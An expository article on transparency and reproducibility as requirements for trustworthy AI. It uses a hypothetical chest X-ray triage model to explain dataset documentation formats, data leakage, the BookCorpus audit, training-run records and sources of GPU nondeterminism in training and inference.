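# Transparency and reproducibility across the AI life cycle as requirements for trustworthy AI

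## What transparency and reproducibility mean for an AI system

Regulators, standards bodies and many researchers want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and their results to be reproducible. A system is transparent when the people concerned with it, whether users, auditors, regulators or the public, can get the relevant information about it. A result is reproducible when an independent team can obtain it again with the original team's code and data. Both requirements often cover the whole AI life cycle, from design through data collection, training, testing, deployment and monitoring to retirement. The usual reason for them is trustworthiness. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) calls reproducibility "a cornerstone of Trustworthy AI".

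The strongest version of the claim is that nobody is justified in relying on an AI system until its developer has documented every stage of its life cycle and outsiders could reproduce the work. Whether every stage must meet that standard depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions, because specialists use several of the key terms in conflicting senses.

A hypothetical system helps define the terms. Suppose a company builds a model that flags chest X-rays a radiologist should read urgently. It has 100,000 images from three hospitals to build the model and a test set of 2,000 images, 200 of which show urgent cases such as a collapsed lung. The model only reorders the queue and makes no diagnosis, but a mistake may leave a patient with a collapsed lung waiting behind a morning's worth of routine scans. A hospital also needs to know the mix of cases in the test set, because it can learn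 very little from the accuracy score alone. A model that flagged nothing would be right about 1,800 of the 2,000 images, so the company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy for a product that misses every urgent case.

### The life cycle and the records it leaves

Papers divide the AI life cycle differently. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) lists five stages: data preparation, algorithm design, development, deployment and management. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) lists only design, development and deployment, and includes monitoring in deployment. Both divisions cover much the same work. A finer division into seven stages has the advantage that each stage leaves its own kind of record.

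| Stage | What happens to the X-ray model | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company decides that the model will reorder the queue and will not diagnose | Statement of intended use, with reasons for the main choices |
| Data collection | Three hospitals supply images and radiologists label them | Datasheet and provenance record |
| Training | A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to fit the labels | Code version, settings, software, hardware and the resulting weights |
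| Testing | The company runs the model on the 2,000 test images | Test report with the images used, the measure and the scores |
| Deployment | Hospitals install the model | Model card or system card |
| Monitoring | The model scores new patients' images while staff watch for errors | Logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and incidents |
| Retirement | Hospitals switch the model off | Date, reason and an archive of everything above |

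Some of these documents have standard names. A datasheet is a structured document that describes why and how a dataset was made, what it contains and how others may use it. A provenance record is a dated history of where each dataset, piece of code or model came from and what people did to it. A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. Developers of large general-purpose systems often publish a longer system card, which also covers safety tests.

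The best reason to want all of these records, even though the test report already has the score, is that a fault made at one stage often shows only in the records of another. Suppose some patients had several X-rays, and the company put one image of a patient into the training data and another into the test set. The model may then do well on the test partly because it was trained on images of the same patients. This is data leakage, in which information from the test data, or information that would be unavailable in real use, reaches the model during training and inflates its score. The test report would not show the problem, and only someone who compared the patient lists for the two sets of images would find it.

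The records should also make it possible to trace a failure in use back to its cause. If the model misses a collapsed lung a year after installation, the hospital's log should show which version was running, the training record for that version should show the settings and the list of images, and the provenance record should show the source of each image. If the company retrained the model in March and kept no note of which images it added, the failure can't be traced back further than March, however good the other documents are. Li and colleagues argue that a breach in any single link can undermine the trustworthiness of the whole system. This is a reason to check every stage, though it doesn't show that the check must always be a written record.

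### Trust, trustworthiness and three kinds of openness

ETSI, a European standards organisation, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness in its *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026). Trust is a subjective state of mind that varies between people and over time. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and is more objective because it consists of many measurable characteristics. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system, while trustworthiness is what justifies relying on it.

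ETSI proposes documenting the characteristics of trustworthiness to increase trust, but more trust is a gain only where the model deserves it. Extensive documentation can raise a hospital's trust in a poor model, and a radiologist who has never read it may distrust a good one. Documentation helps people trust the right models if someone competent reads it and is free to act on the problems it reveals.

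Li and colleagues treat AI as a software system and define transparency as disclosing information about its entire life cycle. This information includes design purposes, data sources, hardware requirements, configurations, working conditions, expected usage and performance. Different people need different parts of it, and publication is only one way to provide it. A patient may want to know what happens to her X-ray after the visit, the hospital's managers want error rates, and a regulator wants to know whether the company followed the rules.

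Traceability is the narrower ability to follow a result back to the data, code, settings and decisions that produced it. In the reference entry *Traceability*, Colantonio divides it into tracking the origins of the data, processes and artefacts used in development, and monitoring the model's performance once it is in use. She also includes the measures that make a model reproducible.

Explainability is a separate property, the ability to say why a model gave a particular output. If a model misses a collapsed lung, traceability means being able to establish which version of the model scored the image and which images that version was trained on, while explainability means being able to say what about the image led to the low score.

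A system can have any of these properties without the others. Modern image models are typically deep neural networks with millions of weights that are hard to interpret, so a company could keep complete records of how it trained one and still be unable to explain a single output. A ten-line scoring rule found on an old hospital computer is easy to explain but impossible to trace. A company that keeps complete records on a locked server has traceability without much transparency, at least until an auditor gets access.

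### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

Suppose the company reports that its model caught 180 of the 200 urgent cases. If the company's engineers rerun everything with the same materials and get the same result, the result is repeatable. If a university team gets the same result with the company's code and images, it is reproducible. If another team writes its own program or gathers its own X-rays and reaches the same conclusion, the finding is replicable.

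Albertoni and colleagues recommend roughly these senses after surveying the literature, but many people use others. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, describe three camps identified by the researcher Lorena Barba. One uses the words interchangeably, another uses "reproducible" and "replicable" much as above, and the third swaps their meanings. They also cite a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell the three terms apart.

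The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines reproducibility as an independent group obtaining the same result using the author's own artefacts (the code, data and scripts), and replicability as the group doing so with artefacts it develops completely independently. ACM used the two terms the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, an American standards body (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). It did not alter the papers that already had badges, but put the history on their catalogue pages. "Results Replicated" on an older paper therefore means roughly the same as "Results Reproduced" on a newer one.

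ACM sorts studies by who did the work and with what materials. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, looks at the conclusion instead. On his definition an experiment is reproducible if other investigators, working from whatever documentation the original team shared, can carry it out and come to the same conclusions. He makes no distinction between reproducing and replicating. His definition allows for three types of success, which the X-ray test can illustrate:

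- The new team's model gives the same output for every one of the 2,000 images. Gundersen calls this outcome reproducible.
- The outputs differ on a few images and the model catches 178 urgent cases, but the same analysis still supports the same conclusion, that the model is good enough to reorder the queue. This is analysis reproducible.
- The team analyses its outputs with a different measure and still reaches that conclusion. This is interpretation reproducible.

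None of these three requires the two models to be bit-identical, meaning that their weights agree in every digit. However, two bit-identical models run in the same way should pass even the strictest.

Gundersen also grades experiments by what the original team shared: a description only (R1), description and code (R2), description and data (R3), or all three (R4). Sharing more makes a result easier to reproduce, but a successful reproduction is then weaker evidence for the conclusion. Rerunning the shared code on the shared data confirms that they produce the reported result, while reproducing the result from the description alone, with new code and new data, suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the original code or data.

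"Independent researchers reproduced the result" may mean different things. A team that wrote its own program from the company's description and caught 178 cases has reproduced the result in Gundersen's sense. Under ACM's definition, the team has replicated the result if 178 counts as close enough. In an essay for the OECD, Gundersen complains that the prevailing definitions do not specify what a reproducibility experiment involves or what it means to reproduce results.

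In Gundersen's view, having other people run the same program on the same hardware is worth very little, since only the person running it has changed. Desai and colleagues agree that a rerun without any check of the experiment's correctness adds nothing material to its trustworthiness. They count a study as a reproduction only if the outside team also verifies that the original implementation was correct, and they rank replication above reproduction.

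This seems too harsh for a product already used in hospitals. A failed rerun is useful to an auditor because it can show that the records are incomplete, the training process gives unstable results, or the model on sale differs from the one in the test report. The critics are right about successful reruns, though. If the radiologists mislabelled fifty test images, a faithful rerun repeats all fifty errors. Gundersen holds that reproducing an experiment strengthens belief in its result, while only new and different experiments strengthen belief in the hypothesis behind it. A fourth hospital cannot learn how the model copes with its own scanners and patients from any number of reruns on the same 2,000 images.

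### Where the demand came from

The idea that others should be able to repeat a finding dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Robert Boyle used it to defend his air-pump experiments. It has become urgent because of the replication crisis, the discovery over the past two decades that many published findings fail when other scientists try to repeat them. Desai and colleagues cite the best-known figures, from a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 researchers. More than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. These figures count researchers who have ever failed, so they don't measure how often findings fail.

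Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tested reproducibility in AI directly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They selected 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not practically get, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They reproduced half of these, six fully and five partly. The success rate, full or partial, was 86% for the seven papers whose original teams had shared code and data, and 33% for the fifteen whose teams had shared only data. The gap is large, but the groups were small, and some of the papers counted as failures will have been reproducible with more time.

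The demand discussed so far applied to scientific papers. It reached AI products through ethics guidelines. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements. One is transparency, which covers traceability, explainability and communication. In the passage on traceability, which the EU-funded project PANELFIT reproduces, the group calls on developers to document the datasets and processes behind a system's decisions, including data gathering, data labelling and the algorithms, "to the best possible standard". It also calls on them to document the decisions themselves. The group reasoned that these records would help people find out why a decision was wrong and perhaps prevent the next mistake. But "the best possible standard" is too vague for developers to know how much documentation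 is enough.

A year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that principles of this kind were only a first step. They are not binding, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer follows them. The paper noted that airline passengers trust an aircraft maker largely because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, rather than its publicity about safety. It argued that AI developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. "Our X-ray model is safe" hardly qualifies, but "Version 2 of our X-ray model caught 180 of these 200 urgent cases" does, provided that someone outside the company has access to that version and the cases.

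One of the ten recommendations from Brundage and colleagues is that standards bodies work with academia and industry on requirements for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. An audit trail here is a record of critical information about how people developed and deployed a system. Brundage and colleagues describe making verifiable claims as "part of, but not equivalent to, trustworthy AI development". A developer's values also matter, as does its readiness to involve the people its systems affect and give them some recourse. They add that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

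Reproducibility has no fixed place in this literature. Li and colleagues list it as one of eight aspects of trustworthiness, separate from transparency, and argue that verifying the computations behind a system helps people detect and reduce risks such as unintended bias. The EU group put it under technical robustness and safety. According to the summary in the University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems*, this requires systems to be "accurate, reliable and reproducible". Colantonio includes it in traceability, and so in effect in transparency. Kowald and colleagues strongly recommend a commitment to reproducibility, but they leave it off their list of six requirements and describe it as one of several overarching aspects that underpin the six.

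These differences matter in practice. If reproducibility is a requirement of its own, a company that cannot let outsiders rerun its training fails one of the requirements for trustworthiness. If it is one means of achieving transparency or robustness, the company may be able to offer a substitute, such as an independent test on new X-rays. Defenders and critics of the strong claim disagree mainly about whether such substitutes are ever good enough. Despite this disagreement, assessors and legislators have had to choose which records to ask for, as the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS did in its assessment catalogue and the European Union did in its AI Act.

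## Documenting the data

The first records in the life cycle describe the data. The X-ray company's dataset needs a description even though anyone with access can open the files, because the files hold only images and labels. They don't show why the company chose those three hospitals, whether the patients agreed, what instructions the radiologists worked from or how many images were discarded, and the people who know may have left by the time a hospital asks.

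In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the datasheet to keep such facts with the data. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The datasheet's questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The list is long, and in the numbered version in *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024), the maintenance questions start at number 50.

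### Who writes what, and when

Gebru and colleagues want the makers of a dataset to read all the questions before collecting anything, then answer each group of questions during the stage it concerns. Reading them early matters because some omissions are hard to repair. For example, a company that first thinks about consent when it already has 100,000 images can't easily go back to the patients. Gebru and colleagues also oppose automating the process, because its main purpose for the makers is to get them to think about their choices while they can still change them.

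Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were originally grouped in a separate section, so the researchers spread them across the other stages. After advice from lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

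They address the questions to a dataset's creators in general. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, recommend giving each field to the person best placed to fill it in. For the hypothetical X-ray data, part of the result might look like this:

| Part | Who writes it, and when | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Product lead, before collection | To build and test a model that moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue |
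| Sources | Data manager, as the images arrive | Three hospitals, adult patients, 2019 to 2023 |
| Collection | Hospital imaging staff, at export | All chest X-rays from fixed machines; none from portable ones |
| Consent and licence | Each hospital's data protection officer, before export | Ethics committees approved use without individual consent; the licence covers this product and forbids publication |
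| Identifiers | Hospital imaging staff, at export | Hospitals replaced names with one random code per patient; 50,000 patients have one image each, and 20,000 have several |
| Labelling | Lead radiologist, during labelling | Two radiologists labelled each image and a third settled disagreements; instructions attached |
| Cleaning | Engineer, on the day | Removed 3,100 blurred images, leaving 102,000; kept the originals |
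| Splits | Engineer, before training | 100,000 images to build the model and 2,000 to test it, chosen at random image by image |
| Known gaps | Lead radiologist, before release | No children; no patients too ill to leave their beds |
| Permitted uses | Product lead and lawyer, before release | Ordering the queue for adult patients; no diagnosis |
| Maintenance | Data manager, at release and at every change | Named contact; new version number and new datasheet for each update |

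The writer's expertise affects the entry on known gaps. An engineer would see leaving out images from portable machines as a technical choice that keeps the images uniform. A radiologist would know that hospitals use those machines for patients who can't be moved, so the dataset lacks many of the people most likely to need an urgent reading.

### What the line on patient identifiers reveals

A reader who compares the entry on identifiers with the entry on splits can find a fault. The 20,000 patients with several X-rays account for 52,000 of the 102,000 images, so about 1,020 of 2,000 randomly chosen test images will come from them. For each of these test images, any other image of the same patient has a 98% chance (100,000 out of 101,999) of being among the 100,000 used to build the model. So about half the test set shows people who also appear in the training data, which is data leakage.

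The remedy is to split the data by patient, so that all of a person's images go to the same side. The company can do this only because each hospital gave each patient a single code. If the hospitals had protected privacy by giving every image its own code, nobody at the company could have grouped the images or noticed the problem. For medical images, the most valuable datasheet question may be whether the relationships between individual items are explicit. A patient who visited two of the three hospitals still has two codes, so that person's images could still end up on both sides.

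The datasheet describes the dataset as a whole. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend it as proof of a dataset's contents or as a tool for tracking provenance or versions, so the company still needs a separate provenance record for the individual images.

### Datasheets and their relatives

Several other formats appeared at about the same time. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for documenting collections of speech and writing, partly to reduce exclusion and bias in language technology. A data statement focuses on the people who spoke, wrote or labelled the text, including their age, gender, ethnicity and native language. Software trained on one population's language may work badly for another's, and readers can't foresee this without knowing whose language was used.

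Data cards grew out of work in which Pushkarna and colleagues helped 12 teams at a large technology company produce 22 cards. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) introduced a label modelled on those on packaged food, with seven sample modules. Data practitioners then told its designers that no single fixed label could suit every user of a dataset. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2022), presents a second version in which readers pick an intended use and see relevant warnings, coloured to show whether a remedy is known.

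| Format | Main readers | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Makers and users of datasets, mostly experts | More than 50 questions, with open answers | Staff time at every stage; no automation, by design |
| Data statement | Developers and users of language technology | Nine parts, plus a summary of 60–100 words | Gathering personal details about speakers and labellers |
| Data card | People who review a dataset or decide on its use, including non-specialists with expert help | 31 themes, each at several levels of detail | A few days for one team that had already finished its dataset |
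| Nutrition label | Data scientists choosing a dataset | Three screens | Partly automated, but the label's makers need access to the data |

The figure of a few days comes from a single team, so it is weak evidence about other datasets. A shorter format also isn't necessarily more useful for the effort it takes. Pushkarna and colleagues found that the easiest questions to answer, such as whether a dataset contains sensitive attributes, weren't very useful to readers. The hardest were about the reasons for decisions, because the makers had to explain things they knew but had never written down. Those answers helped readers assess risks.

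They also saw that teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset, which saved time but carried wrong answers into the new card. When unsure, teams wrote "N/A", so a reader couldn't tell whether the question didn't apply or nobody knew the answer. Participants rated known unknowns as highly as known facts, and Bender and Friedman likewise prefer an open statement that information is unavailable to a blank.

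The number of formats has since grown. Micheli, Hupont and colleagues (2023) screened more than 2,200 papers for *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* and found 36 distinct approaches. Fifteen are questionnaires, 15 are information sheets, four are sets of modular components and two are checklists. Developers are among the intended readers of 32 of them, but only six address the people whose data goes into a system or whom it affects.

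Micheli and colleagues identify three main gaps. Few approaches help people share and reuse data, most cover data and models but neglect the system around them, and none suits the very large systems that run online platforms. The second gap matters most for the X-ray company, because even a perfect datasheet and model description would omit the hospital software that displays the queue and the radiologist's means of overriding it. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the datasheet questions cover maintenance in general but not the security of the dataset, such as who could have tampered with the labels.

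Micheli and colleagues catalogued what the approaches contain and whom they are for. They left to later research how organisations produce the documents and how well the documents serve their readers, arguably the questions a buyer would most like answered. An international workshop on data statements partly addressed the first question. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) had 38 practitioners from 16 countries write statements for 29 datasets, and revised the format based on the difficulties the practitioners had.

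### How often people fill them in

The best evidence on everyday practice comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Its template for dataset cards has five sections, and *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), by the cards' designers, calls for authors to keep updating them after publication. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed all 7,433 cards that had any content in March 2023. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had something in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

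Good documentation may attract users, but better-resourced teams may also produce datasets that are both popular and well documented, or datasets may gain fuller cards because people use them and ask questions. The study can't separate these explanations. Its test of completeness also didn't measure accuracy, since software only looked for the section headings and checked that text followed.

The comparison also leaves out datasets without a card. In 2023, only 30.9% of the 24,065 datasets on the site had a card with any content, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

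The content of the cards is a bigger worry. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations took up 2.1% of the text, while description and structure took up about 70%. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found similar omissions in a random sample of 321 cards from July 2022. Only 12% gave information about the people who labelled the data, 18% about who had produced the source material, and 41% about the licence. Hugging Face has grown enormously since, so the proportions may have changed. But the pattern makes sense, because establishing where data came from takes more work than describing a file's structure, and disclosing it may embarrass the publisher.

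### BookCorpus, documented years later

Partnership on AI, which brings companies and other groups together to agree on good practice, warns that some information may be permanently lost unless people document a system while they develop it. BookCorpus is one example. Researchers from Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled this dataset around 2014 from free books on Smashwords, a site for self-published ebooks. They described it in a short paragraph and six summary statistics, yet it later helped train more than thirty language models, including Google's BERT and early members of OpenAI's GPT series.

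In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) answered the datasheet questions for BookCorpus, a dataset they had not created. Its creators had reported 11,038 books, but only 7,185 were unique. Ninety-eight files were empty, and hundreds more were below the collection's 20,000-word minimum, probably because they were truncated. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Many books carried notices that forbade redistribution, and their authors had not consented to their use in the dataset.

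All of this could still be counted from the files, but other information was missing. Bandy and Vincent had to write "Unknown" for who had collected the books and when, and for whether anyone had saved the text before it was cleaned. The official copy was no longer public, and they got theirs through a security flaw in the creators' website, which they reported. They could not be sure that it was the version used to train BERT. The individual book files also contained over 170 million fewer words than the combined text, a difference they couldn't fully explain.

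Documenting a dataset after it is finished works better when the people who made it can still be consulted. The team that finished its data card in a few days had also started after completing its dataset, but its members remembered their decisions and had kept their analyses. When reviewers noticed that nearly 40% of the labels for people's apparent age range were "unknown", they could ask the team what criteria it had used. Nobody could learn that kind of detail about BookCorpus from its files.

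Bandy and Vincent examined the data but did not retrain any models, so their work doesn't establish how much harm the faults did. Duplicates may have mattered little for the original purpose of matching passages in books with scenes in films. They matter more for language models, whose developers usually try to remove repeated text. A datasheet in 2014 would have let those developers decide whether the faults mattered for their models.

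### Data from the open web

Two people could check the files in BookCorpus, which is small by current standards, but nobody can describe billions of web pages or images one by one. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) describes most training datasets for large language models as poorly documented, if documented at all. For data on this scale, a realistic record covers the sources, dates and filtering rules, with statistics and samples instead of a full inventory. This is much weaker than the X-ray company's record, because a rule for removing personal information shows only what the developers tried to remove, and some of it may remain in the data.

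Consent is even harder to document. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a large collection of images and text from the web. Owners had signalled restrictions in several ways, including copyright notices, watermarks and data embedded in image files. The sets of restricted items found by each search method overlapped very little, so a developer who checks for one kind of signal and records the data as clear will miss most of the objections that the other checks would find. Robots.txt, the usual file for instructing web crawlers, covers only scraping, not later use of the material. The audit's recommendations include recording the web page each item came from.

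A web address is an unreliable record, though, because pages change or vanish. If a dataset consists of links, two teams that download it a year apart will train on different material. Keeping copies solves that problem but may infringe copyright, and publishing them may expose personal data. Partnership on AI gives the example of a medical image system whose developers could become more transparent by publishing the training images, but doing so would violate many patients' privacy. The X-ray company can publish its datasheet and keep the images under controlled access. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that even a datasheet carries some legal risk for its publisher. That risk may help explain why many developers of large models disclose little about their training data and why the EU now requires a public summary.

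Researchers have tried to trace data sources after collection. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) lists large audits of text and image collections and notes that little work had examined how owners' consent changes over time. Permission given at collection may no longer hold by the next training run. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that audits AI datasets, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections.

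The same paper describes tools that build the record during development. MLflow2PROV, for example, extracts a history of data and processing steps from common machine-learning software, with little extra work for engineers. Automation is less of a problem here than in a datasheet, because logging which file entered a program on which date takes no reflection. Other methods use cryptography to certify statistical properties of the training data, such as the share of images from each hospital, without revealing the data. These tools can make records of the later steps much more reliable, but they can't supply facts that nobody recorded at the source, such as what a hospital's patients had agreed to.

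## Recording a training run so that it can be repeated

A complete datasheet is not enough for anyone to retrain the X-ray model. Training starts from random weights. The program shows the model a small group of images, called a batch, measures its errors, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. It then repeats this step with the next batch. With batches of 32, one pass through the 100,000 images takes 3,125 steps, and 20 passes take 62,500. The final weights depend on everything that influenced any of those steps.

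*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a model's behaviour, including the weights, the code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software and the hardware. In practice, anyone who wants to repeat a run also needs logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

| What to store | Entry for the X-ray model | What happens to a rerun without it |
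|---|---|---|
| Code version | Identifier of the exact version in the company's code archive | The team runs newer code, which may resize the images differently, and can't tell why the score moved |
| Data version | List of the 100,000 image files, with a hash of each | The team can't tell whether it has the same images |
| Settings | Batch size, number of passes, size of each adjustment | The team has to guess, and a bad guess can ruin the training |
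| Random seeds | Starting number for every random-number generator | The starting weights and the order of the images differ, so the model does too, though its score is usually similar |
| Software environment | Versions of the training framework, chip libraries and driver, preferably as a saved copy of the whole installation | Newer libraries may round differently, or the old code may not run at all |
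| Hardware | Chip model, number of chips and how they share the work | Small rounding differences appear from the first step |
| Checkpoints | Weights and the program's internal state, every 1,000 steps | After a crash or a suspicious result, the team has to start again from the beginning |
| Logs | Error at every step, plus each restart or manual change and the reason for it | The team can't follow changes made during the run or find the point where two runs parted |

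A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of an X-ray changes its hash, so a team can quickly confirm that its 100,000 files match the originals by comparing hashes. A single hash for the whole dataset wouldn't show which image had changed, so it helps to keep one per file. Hashes can't restore a missing image, so the team also has to store the images.

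A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The same seed gives the same choices only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order. If four processes load images in parallel and share one generator, the first number goes to whichever process draws first, which can differ between runs. Hatta therefore lists the drawn numbers and the seeds as separate items.

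Logs matter most in long runs, because people change things along the way. Marin, an open project that trained a language model with 32 billion weights, cut its batch size to 7,680 so that the batch would divide evenly among three groups of chips, then went back to 8,192 after moving to other hardware. For roughly the first 70,000 steps, the model's error jumped much more often than it had in the project's smaller model. The team switched architecture and restarted during the run. After so many changes, an outsider could not repeat the run from its final settings alone. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project logged settings, code versions, datasets and results throughout.

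People leave some inputs out of their records because they don't think of them as inputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the answers language models gave on different chips. They noticed that the standard template for one model, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into every prompt. In tests that ran over two calendar days, the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts seemed to differ because of the chip but actually differed because of the date. The X-ray company would make a similar mistake if its code selected "all images from the past five years", because the selection would change every day.

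### Why identical inputs can give different results

A team that has everything in the table may still end up with different weights, because computers round. The usual format for decimal numbers keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 to 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, would take 22 digits, so the computer drops the 0.1. The order of the operations then decides the answer:

- (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, because the 0.1 has vanished before the subtraction.
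- 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two large numbers cancel first.

The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The article also shows that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different answers, all extremely close to the true sum of zero.

A neural network computes most of its internal values as sums of hundreds or thousands of products. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can split such a sum among many small processors called cores. If the cores add their partial sums to a shared total as they finish, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. This mainly affects training, because some common routines for calculating how to adjust each weight work this way. Two runs with the same seed on the same chip can therefore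 differ in the last digits after a single step.

Later steps start from those slightly different weights, and the gap can grow. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which two runs that differed only by effects this small produced meaningfully different models. A retrained model also got some examples wrong that it had previously got right. An overall score can stay the same despite such changes. Two versions of the X-ray model could each catch 180 of the 200 urgent cases but have only 170 in common. Each would then catch ten patients the other misses, possibly only because a chip added some numbers in a different order.

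The remedy is to fix the order of addition. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode that switches to routines that do this and stops with an error if no such routine exists. As Yang and colleagues point out, the mode guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform, so the X-ray company would lose that guarantee by upgrading PyTorch or buying different GPUs.

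Other parts of the software may need their own settings. The research group LMSYS helps develop SGLang, a program for running language models. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists the changes that made two training runs of a model with 8 billion weights identical. The team turned on deterministic modes in two frameworks, went back to an older version of one routine and set three other options, one of which controls how chips combine their partial sums. A record could easily omit any of these changes.

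### Batch size and the price of consistent answers

Thinking Machines Lab argues that a language model's answers to users vary mainly because of batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The order in which cores finish is usually not the cause. The lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. When a batch has only a few requests, a fast routine splits each sum among several cores so that none sits idle, but when it has many, the routine gives each core whole sums. The rounding of a user's request therefore depends on how many other requests are in the batch, which the user can neither see nor control.

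The company tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large language model from China. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both are correct, but each token depends on the ones before it, so one small difference can change the rest of the answer. The company then installed batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

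Some differences are more serious. Cooper and colleagues cite a study in which the accuracy of language models on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. That is only about three of the competition's 30 questions, but developers have advertised smaller gains as progress.

The effect also occurs in image generation. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six image-generating models in *Reproducible by Seed?*. Repeating a run exactly, with the same batch, gave an image identical to the last bit. But most models produced a different image in a batch than alone, even with the same prompt and seed. For one model, none of 100 images matched, while another was unaffected at two of the three levels of numerical precision tested. Switching to another type of GPU made about as much difference as changing the batch. Most of the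 altered images were as good as the originals, but that is little help to an auditor who needs to recover a particular output.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities that language models assign to tokens vary from run to run. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less, on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. If the X-ray model behaves the same way, its clear cases will keep their places in the queue, but two borderline patients may swap places depending on how many images the hospital's server is scoring at once.

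*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs with the same inputs gave bit-identical results when the GPU model, the software versions, the format of the compressed weights and the number of chips sharing the work stayed fixed. That is encouraging for anyone who controls the machine, but a customer who uses a model over the internet controls none of these conditions, and the provider may change any of them without notice.

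Making outputs consistent used to slow generation considerably. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers in the normal way, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improving one routine. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% with two of the three routines it tried, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. By November 2026, *Detent* (2026) reported nearly normal speed, achieved by also making the choice between batch-invariant routines independent of the batch.

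Developers have their own reasons to accept the overhead of exact repeatability. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from the scores they receive. One program usually generates the answers and another adjusts the weights. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model in effect learns from a slightly different model's answers. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch caused training to collapse partway through. Training ran smoothly when the two programs agreed bit for bit, though a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse.

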